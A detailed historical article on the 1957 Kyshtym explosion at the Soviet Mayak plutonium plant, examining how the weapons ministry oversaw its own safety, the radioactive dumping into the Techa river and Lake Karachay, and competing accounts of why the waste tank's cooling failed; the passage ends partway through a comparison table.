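# The 1957 Kyshtym disaster and how the Soviet nuclear weapons ministry oversaw its own plutonium plant

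## Mayak, its ministry and who was responsible for safety

The Kyshtym disaster was the explosion of a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the southern Urals, on Sunday 29 September 1957, after faults in a cooling system. It is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because public maps did not show Chelyabinsk-40 (now Ozyorsk), the closed city where the plant's workers lived. About nine-tenths of the radioactivity fell back on the plant's own site. Wind spread the rest along a narrow strip up to 300 kilometres long, the East Urals Radioactive Trace ("the Trace"). These figures come from *The Accident of 1957* (Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues, 2019), a study of the plant's archives by staff of Mayak and of the biophysics institute in Ozyorsk.

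The Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine Building, usually shortened to Minsredmash, ran Mayak and made the country's nuclear weapons, a role its name concealed. The ministry also investigated the explosion, directed the clean-up and kept the event out of the open literature until 1989. Under self-oversight, the body that runs a hazardous activity also sets its limits, measures, inspects, investigates and decides what to disclose. An outside check is a person or body that does not answer to the operator and can learn of a hazard and act on it. Mayak came close to pure self-oversight, but a different ministry had a secret health service for the Soviet nuclear plants. It is hard to determine how much that service could do.

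### How Mayak made plutonium

Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a weapons programme has to make it in a reactor and then extract it in a chemical plant. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, describes Mayak's first reactor as a mass of graphite with 1,124 aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held about 40,000 small uranium cylinders, some 150 tonnes in all, and water flowed through the tubes to carry off heat.

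Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it, releasing two or three more neutrons. Graphite slows these neutrons, making them more likely to split other uranium-235 nuclei and continue the chain reaction. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and turn into neptunium-239 and, within days, into plutonium-239, which is used to make bombs.

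When enough plutonium had built up, operators dropped the cylinders from the bottom of the tubes into a pool and left them under water for several weeks while the shortest-lived radioactive substances decayed. Workers at the radiochemical plant then dissolved the cylinders in nitric acid and separated out the plutonium and reusable uranium. The remaining solution was high-level liquid waste containing most of the fragments of the split atoms.

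Most of those fragments are unstable and give off energy as radiation over periods from seconds to decades. The liquid around them absorbs much of that radiation and warms up. This decay heat needs no chain reaction and cannot be switched off. Medvedev notes that it made cylinders from the first reactor hotter than 100 degrees Celsius after five months of operation. Two of the most common long-lived fragments, strontium-90 and caesium-137, each take about thirty years to lose half their activity, so concentrated waste needs cooling long after the plutonium has been removed. Mayak poured much of its early waste into the local river, the Techa, but it had to cool the waste it kept in tanks.

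### Units of radiation

The curie (Ci) is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion decays a second. The modern unit, the becquerel, is one decay a second, so a million curies make 37 petabecquerels (PBq). Vasilenko and colleagues put the 1957 release at 20 million curies, or 740 PBq, of which about 2 million curies went into the Trace. The Soviets usually measured land contamination as strontium-90 density, in curies per square kilometre.

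None of this gives the dose a person receives. Soviet dosimetrists (the staff who measured exposure) used the roentgen (R) for that, a measure of how strongly gamma rays or X-rays ionise air. The gray (Gy) measures the energy a kilogram of tissue absorbs, and the sievert (Sv) is that energy weighted for how harmful the type of radiation is to the body. For gamma rays, 1 R is roughly 0.01 Gy in tissue, and 1 Gy equals 1 Sv. Older Russian documents also use the rem, a hundredth of a sievert. A dose of 100 R over a short time can cause radiation sickness, while the usual limit for radiation workers today is an average of 0.02 Sv a year.

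### The rush for a bomb, 1945–1949

According to Cochran and Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of the atomic project on 7 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the middle of the month, Stalin summoned Boris Vannikov, the commissar for munitions, and told him to supply atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time". Beria supervised the project through a Special Committee, and Vannikov headed the new First Main Directorate, which administered it.

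Construction near Kyshtym followed a March 1946 instruction that Stalin himself signed. According to Medvedev, the first 10,000 prisoners arrived that July, and by 1948 there were 45,000 builders, prisoners and soldiers on the site. The reactor started in June 1948, and the first Soviet atomic bomb exploded in August 1949.

Medvedev writes that the plant hardly measured workers' doses in its first months of operation, introduced special health rules only in 1949, after several fatal exposures, and gave prisoners no dosimeters. But Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues (2015) state in *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* that the workforce has been monitored continuously since the plant opened. The two accounts are compatible only if "workforce" excludes prisoners and soldiers, and if even very limited measurement in 1948 counts as monitoring. Both sources report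 very high doses. Deltour and colleagues give a yearly mean of around 0.2 Gy or more until 1953 for staff of the main plants. Medvedev gives an average of 113 rem, more than 1 Sv, for the radiochemical plant in 1951.

A decision in early 1949 shows how the project's leaders weighed safety against output. Operators shut down the reactor on 20 January because its aluminium tubes had corroded and begun to leak. The normal, safe way to unload the uranium was to drop it into the pool, but that would damage many of the cylinders, and the country had too little fresh uranium for a second load. Workers could instead draw the cylinders out through the top and sort them by hand, but this would expose them to heavy radiation. According to Medvedev, Beria, Vannikov, Beria's deputy Avraami Zavenyagin and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, together chose to save the uranium. The work took 39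 days and covered 39,000 cylinders. Kurchatov shared the exposure by sorting some of them himself. Yefim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, later wrote that the irradiation of the staff had been accepted in order to save the uranium.

### From Beria's directorate to Slavsky's ministry

In June 1953, the month Beria fell from power, the Soviet leadership turned the First Main Directorate into Minsredmash and added the Interior Ministry's construction branch, which had built the plants with prison labour. The new ministry kept many of the same people. Zavenyagin was its minister from February 1955 until his death at the end of 1956. Slavsky took the post in 1957, shortly before the explosion, and Cochran and Norris write that he led the nuclear programme almost without a break until 1986.

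Slavsky, the official responsible for Mayak in September 1957, had been an engineer there in its worst years. He knew the plant's dangers at first hand, and had also seen it maintain its output despite them.

Authority over the plant ran in a single line from the minister through the deputy ministers and the ministry's directorates to the plant's director and its chief engineer, N. A. Semenov. Under this arrangement, a plant commission drew up the 1957 clean-up plan, and Slavsky and A. D. Zverev, who headed one of the directorates, approved it. Churin, one of the deputy ministers, was a former director of Mayak.

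Secrecy and controls in Chelyabinsk-40 blocked most other ways for news of a hazard to spread. The city lay 5 to 10 kilometres from the plant, and Deltour and colleagues note that the authorities recorded and restricted movement in and out. Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that people in such cities underwent political vetting and swore an oath of secrecy in return for higher wages and better housing, schools and health care. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* also describes heavy surveillance by the KGB. Medvedev quotes former prisoners and soldiers who had worked on the building site. In 1949, once their terms or service had ended, the authorities shipped them to the mines of Magadan, in the far north-east, so that they could not talk about what they had built. An employee who thought the plant unsafe could tell a superior, but telling anyone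 else was a crime.

### The five oversight functions

Overseeing a dangerous plant involves setting limits, measuring, inspecting with the power to stop work, investigating accidents, and informing those at risk. Responsibility for these functions at Mayak in 1957 was as follows.

| Function | Who held it at Mayak in 1957 | Part played by anyone outside Minsredmash |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | National norms of 1954, with working limits that the ministry could set by order | Hygienists of the Health Ministry's closed branch helped to work out norms |
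| Measuring | The plant's dosimetry service and Central Plant Laboratory | Doctors and researchers of the closed branch, inside the closed city |
| Inspecting, with power to stop work | Closed sanitary stations inspected; the plant and the ministry controlled production | The stations belonged to the Health Ministry |
| Investigating accidents | Minsredmash | No standing independent body |
| Informing those at risk | Minsredmash, under state secrecy | Local councils passed on prohibitions without the reasons |

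The limits came from the "Sanitary Norms for the Design of Enterprises and Laboratories", No. 851, of 11 April 1954. Vasilenko and colleagues report that the norms allowed a worker 15 R a year, or 0.05 R a day, and up to 25 R in a year with a radiation accident. The daily limit adds up to the yearly one over 300 working days. Fifteen roentgens is about 0.15 Gy, roughly seven times today's usual annual limit. It was still less than the average dose that Deltour and colleagues give for the years before 1953, so on paper the norms did tighten the control of exposure.

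The norms still left large gaps. Between 1954 and 1960 the plant did not have to report doses below 5 R, so it issued no personal dosimeters to people in areas it classed as clean. The villages outside the fence had no general limit. Sembritzki's *Radiation Expertise in the Nuclear Landscapes of the Southern Urals in the 1950s and 1960s* dates the first general permissible doses to 1960. The norms did not bind the ministry very tightly either, since it issued an order with its own daily doses after the explosion.

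The plant monitored its own radiation. Its dosimetrists ran fixed instruments with alarms in the production buildings and gave film badges to the staff of the main shops. The Central Plant Laboratory, which did the plant's analytical and research work, answered to the same management. There is no reason to think these people were incompetent. When the cloud from the tank crossed the site in 1957, the alarms went off, and the dosimetrists of the various shops found the contamination and reported it to the plant's dispatcher. But the managers decided whether the report went any further, and they also had to deliver plutonium.

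### The Health Ministry's closed branch

Inspection is the weakest part of the case that Mayak's oversight was purely internal. In August 1947, ten months before the first reactor started, the Soviet government set up a Third Main Directorate under the Health Ministry to provide medical and sanitary services to the nuclear industry. Two sources confirm the month and year: *Interregional Directorate No. 1 of the FMBA of Russia* (Solomai, Linok and colleagues, 2026), an official history from the agency that descends from the directorate, and *Branch No. 2 of the Institute of Biophysics* (2024), an anniversary notice. The notice also lists the directorate's medical units, state sanitary inspection service and research institutes.

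Solomai and colleagues also describe the inspectors' chain of command. From 1947 the directorate opened sanitary stations inside the medical units of the nuclear plants to check that the plants kept to the norms, and by 1950 there were six. Avetik Burnazyan, a deputy minister of health, was chief sanitary inspector for these plants. A Central Sanitary-Epidemiological Station, founded in 1954, took over full direction of the service in January 1956. So in September 1957 an inspector at Mayak reported to the Central Station and through it to the Health Ministry, and Slavsky was not part of that chain.

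Formally, this was an outside check, since the inspectors answered to another minister and could get inside, but it is doubtful whether they could act. According to the American National Academies, the directorate existed to give medical and sanitary support to nuclear weapons production, which is a different job from restraining it. Its staff at Mayak worked in the plant's own medical unit, MSO-71, and, from 1953, in a branch of the Institute of Biophysics that grew out of that unit. They lived in the closed city under its rules. Sembritzki found that in the early 1950s, decisions about how far to protect the population depended more or less on how representatives of the plant or of Minsredmash interpreted the data. Nobody else had the measurements, and there was no accepted practice to check their interpretation against.

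Solomai and colleagues, in their account of these years, mention norms, checks and a growing network of stations, but no order that halted a reactor or a chemical line. An agency's anniversary history might well leave out such a dispute, so the omission does not prove that the inspectors lacked the formal power to stop work. Yet while sanitary stations were in place, Mayak exposed its staff to around 0.2 Gy a year for about five years and discharged waste into a river for even longer. This is hard to explain if the inspectors had a veto they could use in practice.

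The ordinary state sanitary inspectors, who checked factories, wells and food elsewhere in Chelyabinsk province, appear to have been excluded from Mayak, though the histories quote no rule that barred them. The state had built a separate, secret inspectorate for these plants, with its own chief inspector, which left the ordinary service no evident role there. Its late involvement after the explosion also suggests exclusion. According to Sembritzki, Churin asked the local sanitary bodies for help in June 1958, nine months after the explosion, because the closed city's medical service could no longer cope. The help concerned contaminated villages and farms, not the plant. (Sembritzki calls Churin deputy minister of health in that passage and deputy minister of Minsredmash in another. The second title is more likely, since officials later looked to him to pay for resettlement.)

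*Maiak 1957 and its aftermath* (2018) dates the ordinary service's first Radiological Groups, the teams meant to enforce radiation safety, to 1958 and reports that they were short of equipment and training. In August 1958, a regional institute for radiation hygiene opened in Chelyabinsk under the health ministry of the Russian republic. It gave the provincial government advice that did not always suit Moscow. In 1962 it merged into a new branch of the Institute of Biophysics, under the Third Main Directorate.

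No outside body had even formal responsibility for the last two functions. The only standing organisation that could investigate a nuclear accident was the ministry whose plant had caused it. A separate state nuclear inspectorate came only in 1983. Sembritzki shows that villagers near the plant were banned from using the river or cutting hay, while the reasons were kept secret. Many ignored the bans because they had no other water or fodder.

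### What the doctors and dosimetrists could do

Specialists inside this system studied its radiation hazards, and some argued for protective measures, so it would be unfair to see them as accomplices or bystanders. In 1951 two of the plant's doctors, Angelina Guskova and Grigorii Baisogolov, treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench beside the radiochemical plant. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose. Guskova, whom Medvedev quotes, traced the exposure to the contaminated soil. In Moscow a small group under the hygienist A. N. Marei studied the Techa and the rivers below it. *Radiation Hygiene and the Safety of the Population* (Shandala, Kiselyov and colleagues, 2024), a history by the group's successors, credits these studies with the resettlement of people from the banks and the end of the dumping. From 1955 other members of the group studied radioactive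 substances in the air and used the results to argue for the size of the protective zones around new Minsredmash plants.

The specialists had some effect. Doses at Mayak fell after 1953, and Solomai and colleagues report that acute occupational radiation illness across the industry dropped more than a hundredfold between 1949 and 1995, which they credit to the protective measures. This is the service's assessment of its own work, and the plants changed greatly over that period, but the decline is not in doubt.

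They could only advise, however, and their advice took effect slowly. Medvedev dates the resettlement along the Techa to 1955, some six years after the dumping began. When their advice failed, they had nowhere else to take it. Shandala and colleagues write that much of the work on the Techa was stamped top secret, which hindered the researchers from publishing or even discussing it. Reports went up to Minsredmash. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskii, who worked in a secret laboratory in the Urals until 1955, called the ministry an "abyss" in which research lay forgotten. Guskova and Baisogolov wrote a paper on two cases of acute radiation sickness for the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, but neither joined the Soviet delegation, and a colleague, Moisei Domshlak, presented it for them.

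## Waste in the Techa River and Lake Karachay

The Techa is a small river, about 240 kilometres long, that rises beside Mayak and drains through larger rivers to the Arctic. In 1949 some 28,000 people lived in about forty villages on its banks, and many of them drank from it and watered their cattle there. Mayak began pouring radioactive waste into the river as soon as the chemical plant started work. Because the episode lasted years, when officials learned of the hazard can be compared with when they acted.

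### How much went into the river

*Radiation Accidents in the Southern Urals (1949–1967) and Their Consequences*, by Soyfer, Degteva and colleagues, reports that 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste, containing 2.75 million curies (about 100 PBq), entered the Techa between 1949 and 1956. About 95 per cent of the activity was released between March 1950 and November 1951, at an average of 4,300 curies a day and as much as 100,000 on some days. Most later work repeats these figures, which come from specialists at Mayak and at a branch of the Institute of Biophysics, writing with the émigré biologist Valery Soyfer.

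*Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association* (Degteva, Shagina and colleagues, 2012) raised the total slightly, to 114 PBq, and attributed about half of it to accidents in late 1951. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* (Wieser, Vasilenko and colleagues, 2014) put the accidental releases at 52 PBq between September and November 1951.

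The accidents involved the tanks in which Mayak was already keeping its high-level liquid waste. Cooling water flowed around the tanks and then ran off to the river. According to Soyfer and colleagues, it sometimes carried away part of the contents after an overflow, a leak or corrosion. Nobody recognised these "wild releases", as staff later called them, until autumn 1951. Mokrov (2007), in *Analysis of reconstruction of the composition of liquid radioactive waste*, compared archived samples with the plant's materials and found that the releases of 1949–1951 matched the fission products in reactor fuel and in a waste tank.

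A Western study, *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993), concluded instead that the plant had no working waste tanks until about 1953 and sent all its waste into the Techa. The study inferred this from the amount of strontium-90 the river had received, some 300,000 curies. Making one gram of plutonium produces about 3.3 curies of strontium-90, so the amount in the river corresponds to roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium. The study estimated that Mayak had made about that much by then, which would leave no strontium-90 to store in tanks.

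Documents from the plant's archive contradict this. Kuznetsov (2025), in *The Classified Illness and the Struggle for Life*, reports that tanks were in use by mid-1951, with cooling water running off them. The calculation also depends on strontium-90 and caesium-137 making up nearly a quarter of the release. Wieser and colleagues estimate their combined share at about 3 per cent, which would correspond to only about 14 kilograms of plutonium and leave plenty of strontium for the tanks. Kuznetsov's chronology is more likely.

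### Who approved the dumping

Kuznetsov names no official who approved the original discharges. A commission that reviewed the chemical plant in 1952 noted that its treatment works, as designed, should have kept the radioactivity in its waste water below three curies a day. The average at the height of the dumping was about 1,400 times that. An earlier commission blamed the excess mainly on solutions from draining and rinsing the equipment, which the designers had not allowed for. The project's leaders may therefore have approved only small discharges, and perhaps no one ever decided to allow the much larger ones.

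The plant had no flow meter or radiation instrument at the outfall until July 1951, which Kuznetsov attributes to the secrecy regime. Without these instruments, staff could not measure the discharge and could hardly keep it within a limit.

On 21 April 1950 Burnazyan, the deputy health minister, wrote to the chief of the plant's medical unit demanding strict observation of pollution in the Techa, especially during the spring flood, and a first report by 5 May. Kuznetsov does not record whether the report arrived or what it contained. The heaviest dumping had begun the month before the letter and continued for another year and a half.

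The letter also weakens Kuznetsov's defence of the plant. He argues that the need for a bomb justified the policy and that nobody then knew how the plant's processes would affect the environment and health. Officials certainly knew less than they did later, but the deputy minister's request for strict observation of the river shows that he did not believe it was harmless.

### The discovery of 1951

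In May and June 1951, more than two years after the first discharges, the plant's own dosimetrists at the Central Plant Laboratory found heavy radioactivity in the silt of the Techa and of the pond at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres below the outfall. In July the director, Boris Muzrukov, approved rules for monitoring the waste water, and staff installed the missing meters.

A commission under the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov made the first full survey of the site and the river in September and October. Soyfer and colleagues date the start of its work to the summer. They report 5 R an hour on the shore at Metlino, enough to give a person a plant worker's yearly limit under the 1954 norms in three hours. The survey also did some damage, because workers had to drain the Koksharov pond, just upstream, to drill into its bed. On 6 October they released at least three-quarters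 of its water into the Metlino pond, along with a good deal of contaminated mud. They then had to release water from the Metlino pond into the river for ten hours to stop the pond from overflowing.

Kuznetsov places 2.37 million of the 2.75 million curies in the sediments of these two ponds and only 24,000 in the Iset, the next river down. By trapping most of the radioactivity, the ponds partly shielded the villages downstream but exposed Metlino to more of it.

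The plant needed somewhere else to put the waste. On 25 May a section of the First Main Directorate's technical council had rejected a proposal to temporarily discharge waste solutions into the soil or low ground beside the chemical plant. Its members insisted that the solutions be purified first, although the purification methods were still at the laboratory stage. On 7 August a five-member commission chose Karachay, a boggy lake 400 metres from the chemical plant with no outlet to the river, and intended to use it for two or three years.

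Slavsky, who later headed the weapons ministry, sat on that commission, as did Burnazyan, the deputy health minister responsible for sanitary inspection. Burnazyan may well have thought Karachay much better than the Techa, and for the villagers it was. But his inspectors would later have had to judge the decision to use Karachay, and the Health Ministry could no longer object to it without opposing a decision its own deputy minister had helped make.

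The diversion took effect in November, and by January 1952 the radioactivity of the water had fallen twentyfold. If the 52 PBq estimate is right, close to half the radioactivity ever discharged into the Techa entered it after the plant had found the contamination and the commission had chosen an alternative.

### Bans without reasons

Muzrukov forbade the people of Metlino to use the pond. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) dates the ban to mid-August 1951 and treats the village as supplied with clean water from then on. According to archival records, however, the new wells were shallow, their water tasted bad, and villagers went on drawing from the pond despite the guards posted on the bank. According to a 1953 medical report, they largely stopped only in 1952.

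The real reason for keeping people away from the river was secret, so the specialists looked for another explanation. Aleksandrov's commission suggested saying that the river carried brucellosis, a cattle disease that also infects people, but the disease was apparently too familiar locally to frighten anyone. A year later Moscow supplied the phrase "epidemiological conditions". In April 1953 a special meeting of scientists and managers settled on "acid and salt chemical discharges". The technical council also asked the Health Ministry to put something harmless but disgusting in the river. The ministry disliked the idea and did not reply.

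Secrecy also hampered the measurements. Each month dosimetrists travelled down the river to sample about forty points. They carried no travel papers and were not allowed to say whom they worked for. Villagers who saw these strangers hiding instruments took the dosimetrists to the local council and the police.

On 12 December 1952 the technical council banned all use of water from the Techa and the Iset. The ban was classified, so nobody could read it out to the people it applied to, and Kuznetsov writes that it took effect only in Metlino. From 1954 village councils had to post watchmen along the banks. The watchmen did not know what the danger was either, and they were among the first to break the rules. Police replaced them in 1956.

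Wells would have protected villagers better than bans, and Aleksandrov's commission calculated that 286 were needed. Beria himself supervised the well-building programme, but it was far behind by the end of 1952. Shishkina and colleagues date the wells in the villages below Metlino to 1953 and 1954, and find that people who lived on the river took in 95 per cent of their strontium-90 between 1950 and 1953. Most villagers therefore got clean water only after drinking from the river had done most of its harm.

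### Resettlement

In January 1953 Zverev, an official of the atomic project, pressed Kurchatov to widen the medical examinations along the river, and Kurchatov arranged for a team from Moscow. That summer the team examined 578 people on the Techa and the Iset and diagnosed 200 of them with "special injury", their term for radiation injury. The injuries had increased since 1952. Marei, who reported the results on 29 August, wrote that the only radical remedy was to move everyone between Metlino and Kurmanovo at least ten kilometres from the river.

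On 31 December 1953 the plant's managers went further than Marei and proposed to Minsredmash that the state should resettle everyone living along the river, beginning with 16 small settlements. In July 1954 the government approved resettling ten of the 16. Officials told the villagers that their collective farms were merging, and the main moves began in spring 1955. The last people left Metlino in 1956.

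About 7,500 people had moved by 1960. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) counts 20 settlements from 1953 onwards, while Kuznetsov counts 19 from 1954. The residents had already received average doses of 0.035 to 1.7 Sv, depending on the village. Many went to a new Metlino beside Lake Kazhakul, which the cloud from the 1957 explosion then crossed.

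| Measure | Hazard or need known | Measure carried out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering the discharge | First waste, early 1949 | July 1951 | Over 2 years |
| Banning pond water at Metlino | May–June 1951 | Mid-August 1951 | 2–3 months |
| Diverting the main flow | May–June 1951 | November 1951 | About 6 months |
| Wells in the other villages | Autumn 1951 | 1953–1954 | About 2–3 years |
| Resettlement | August 1953 | Spring 1955 to 1960 | Nearly 2 to 7 years |

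Within months of learning of the contamination, the plant's managers took the measures that required only an order to their own staff. Measures that needed the help of villagers, farm chairmen and provincial officials took years, partly because most of them could not be told the reason. Moving thousands of people also meant building houses, schools and hospitals for them. Secrecy explains why people kept drinking from the river even when there were finished wells nearby.

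The plan to resettle everyone along the river was abandoned. On 17 March 1957 D. I. Ilyin, the head of the plant's external dosimetry service, wrote to the ministry that recent analyses of water and sediment were good, that a new bypass canal could flush the river, and that resettlement from Muslyumovo downstream should stop. In July the plant's managers added that most of the houses were too decrepit to move, that the full programme would cost at least 100 million roubles, and that nearly all the farmers opposed it. The farmers did not know the reason for the resettlement.

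Ilyin's argument had some merit, because discharges had fallen enormously. But the ministry relied on the plant's own measurements when it gave up on moving the lower villages. Four of those villages, which had 9,229 inhabitants in 1989, remain in Chelyabinsk province. Standring and colleagues reported that strontium-90 in the water at Muslyumovo in summer 2004 averaged six times the level that calls for intervention under Russian rules.

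### From the river to the tanks

As the Techa was being closed as an outlet, the plant needed more room for its most active waste, and new reactors were increasing the amount. In January 1952 Zavenyagin assigned a commission under the radiochemist I. E. Starik to reduce the flow of waste into the river. The commission agreed that all high-level waste should be kept in tanks, but thought that adding more tanks would not be enough to keep up with the waste. As a stopgap, it advised storing the waste in concentrated form, which would take up far less space.

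Concentrating waste packs the same decay heat into a smaller volume, so a tank of concentrated waste depends more heavily on its cooling. The advice made sense for the river, but it shifted part of the danger from the slow exposure of many villagers to a possible sudden failure on the site. There had already been a warning about the tanks. Kuznetsov describes damage to one of them that let radioactivity far above the permitted norms escape with the cooling water into the Techa. One measure to prevent a repetition was raising the dam at Metlino several times between 1952 and 1954, which protected the river but did not make the tank safer.

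The plant relied on more reservoirs for weaker waste. In July 1954 the leaders of the ministry, Minsredmash, ruled that all water above the sanitary norms must be purified or go into closed storage. That September they rejected a proposal, made in a design from Leningrad, to add three clean lakes to the system. Instead they had a new dam built across the Techa, which was finished in 1956. The reservoirs soon proved too small, and polluted water seeped through the new dam until pumps returned it.

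### Karachay after 1951

The temporary arrangement at Karachay lasted for decades. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* reports that by 1990 the lake held 120 million curies of caesium-137 and strontium-90, more than forty times the activity that had gone into the Techa. The dose rate where the waste entered was about 600 R an hour, enough to kill a person who stayed for an hour. Although the lake had no outlet, specialists found its radioactivity in the groundwater in the 1960s.

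Lake Karachay was shrinking, which exposed contaminated silt along its shore. Between 10 April and 15 May 1967, wind carried the dried silt up to 75 kilometres, largely over land that the 1957 explosion had already contaminated. The affected area had 63 settlements and 41,500 inhabitants. The 4,800 who lived nearest received about 13 mSv from external radiation, far less than the highest doses along the Techa.

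Estimates of the 1967 release differ by a factor of nine. Soyfer and colleagues give 600 curies, or 22 terabecquerels, as do Standring and colleagues, while Wieser and colleagues give about 200 terabecquerels. Standring and colleagues also report at least 11 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre over 1,800 square kilometres, and at least 210 over another 34. These minimums add up to about 27 terabecquerels of caesium alone, which is more than the lower estimate for the whole release. Some of that caesium may have been there before 1967, from bomb tests for instance, but the true release was probably well above 22 terabecquerels.

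Workers filled in the shallows of Lake Karachay between 1967 and 1971. From 1984 they sank hollow concrete blocks into the lake, open on one side to trap the sediment, and covered them with rock and soil. They had placed 8,088 blocks by the end of 1991, and the plan in 1990 was to finish by 1995. Mayak was still adding waste to the lake. Standring and colleagues list discharges of about 50, 27 and 24 PBq in 1994, 1995 and 1996. In 1994 alone, the lake therefore received almost half as much radioactivity as the Techa received in all the years of dumping. In 2005 Russian officials planned to end the discharges in 2009.

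Mayak was still putting low-level waste into open reservoirs on the Techa in 2009, more than 50 years after the 1957 explosion and 18 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The strontium-90 in the water below the last dam tripled between 1982 and 2002. According to a court finding quoted by the environmental group Bellona (2011), Mayak's management had 5.5 billion roubles at its disposal between 2001 and 2004, mostly from reprocessing foreign waste. Management knew the risk to the river but spent the money on such things as loans, bonuses and a Moscow office instead of safer waste storage.

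Wind also remains a hazard at the reservoirs. In *Safety analysis of wind-induced resuspension of radioactive materials from the Techensky reservoir cascade coastline*, Pykhova, Ekidin and colleagues (2024) modelled a drought that exposes the reservoirs' shores. They estimated the yearly chance of drought combined with a light wind at about one in 500, and of drought combined with a gale at less than one in a million. With a gale, people in the nearest settlements would receive a little over 0.2 mSv in the first year.

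## How the waste tank exploded

Mayak stored the high-level liquid waste that it kept out of the Techa in a buried complex called C-3, about two kilometres from the radiochemical plant. On 29 September 1957, tank 14 there exploded. It had lost its cooling, and decay heat had boiled away the water and then heated the remaining salts until they reacted. Accounts broadly agree on this sequence but differ on when and why the cooling stopped, and their estimates of the explosion's force range from about 2 to 170 tonnes of TNT.

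### Tanks that nobody could repair

The store opened in 1953, according to Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993) in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, so its tanks were probably not the ones that leaked into the river in 1951. It was a rectangular concrete pit with walls 1.5 metres thick and a stainless-steel lining. It had room for 20 stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres each, at a depth of 8.2 metres. A plan in *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (2013), a presentation by the Mayak specialists Batorshin and Mokrov, shows two rows of ten numbered cells, though some Western reports gave the number of tanks as 16. A concrete lid about a metre thick covered the tank that exploded.

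Water flowing through the gap between each tank and the wall around it carried off the decay heat. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) reports that the design gave workers no way to repair a damaged heat exchanger, the equipment that passed the heat to the water. Some of the monitoring instruments failed, and Cochran and colleagues write that the radiation in the pit was too strong for anyone to repair them.

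The tanks also tended to float. A full-sized tank displaces about 300 tonnes of water when submerged, and as the solution inside evaporated, the tank became lighter and rose. This broke the seals on the pipes that carried the waste, and waste leaked into the cooling water. The plant then had to treat the cooling water in the same works that processed the waste, but those works did not have the capacity. The staff therefore switched to a "periodic cooling mode", cooling the tanks only some of the time.

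The effort to protect the Techa probably contributed to the decision to cool the tanks less. The plant could no longer let contaminated cooling water run off into the river, so each leak at C-3 used up treatment capacity, and less cooling meant less water to treat.

### Fuel and oxidiser in the same solution

Mayak extracted its plutonium by an acetate process never used in the West. According to Naseer's *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (2023), the chemists dissolved the irradiated uranium in nitric acid, changed the oxidation state of the plutonium, and added acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) and a base. The uranium and plutonium then came out of the solution as a solid acetate salt.

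Cochran and colleagues report that the liquid waste still contained up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate per litre. Sodium acetate contains carbon and hydrogen, so it can burn. Sodium nitrate gives off oxygen when it is hot enough, so a dry mixture of the two can burn without air, as gunpowder does.

The water kept the mixture safe because a boiling solution stays within some tens of degrees of 100 °C, far below the temperature at which nitrate and acetate react strongly. Extra heat went into making steam until the water was gone, and then it raised the temperature of the salts.

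Naseer names ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser and explosive, instead of sodium nitrate. This version may come from American scientists who tried in 1980 to work out the cause from published Soviet research. According to Kabakchi and colleagues, the Americans noticed that the fallout contained unusually little caesium and supposed that the plant had removed it with an ammonium compound, which would have left ammonium nitrate in the waste. Sodium nitrate is more likely because the acetate process would have left it in the waste.

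The solution stood in the tanks for about a year while the shorter-lived fission products decayed. The plant then treated it again to recover more plutonium and uranium.

### How long the tank took to dry out

A rough estimate of the decay heat, which does not come from any of the published accounts, helps in judging between them. The tank held about 740 PBq when it exploded, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays a second. For this mixture of fission products, each decay releases about 0.7 million electronvolts (MeV) on average, and one MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Therefore:

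heat = 7.4 × 10¹⁷ × 0.7 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 83,000 watts

That is roughly 80 kilowatts, about as much as 40 electric kettles running continuously. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes 2.26 million joules, so this much heat could boil away about 3 tonnes of water a day if no heat escaped.

*The Secret Plant "Mayak"*, a Russian slide presentation that gives no source for its figures, puts the original contents of the tank at about 256 cubic metres. At the concentrations above, that volume contains well over 200 tonnes of water. Boiling it away would have taken more than two months, after a week or more of warming up. Some heat escaped into the concrete and the ground, which would have slowed the drying, but the waste was more radioactive, and therefore hotter, in the preceding months.

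The last stage could have been much quicker. With no water left and no heat escaping, 80 kilowatts would warm 75 tonnes of dry salt by about 60 °C a day. At that rate, the salts could have gone from 100 °C to 340 °C in about four days.

### When the cooling stopped

An article by Kabakchi and colleagues gives the most damaging account. In 1956 the plant shut off a faulty heat exchanger. The plant's specialists calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore cooling for more than a year. The article's claim that this calculation was wrong relies on a July 1989 *Washington Post* report about a Soviet description of the accident. The article does not set out the calculation or name the people who made it.

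Two later publications put the failure much closer to the explosion. Ondrejcsik and Vass (2025), in the Hungarian conference paper *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster*, date it to September 1957. StrålevernInfo (2007), a bulletin from the Norwegian radiation authority, dates it to 29 September, the day of the explosion.

| Account | When cooling failed | Cause of the failure | How the salts ignited |
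|---|---|---|---|
| Kabakchi and colleagues | 1956 | Plant shut off a faulty heat exchanger and wrongly judged the waste stable | Spark from a faulty instrument |
| Cochran and colleagues | No date | Cooling failed in a tank without working monitors | Heating to 350 °C |
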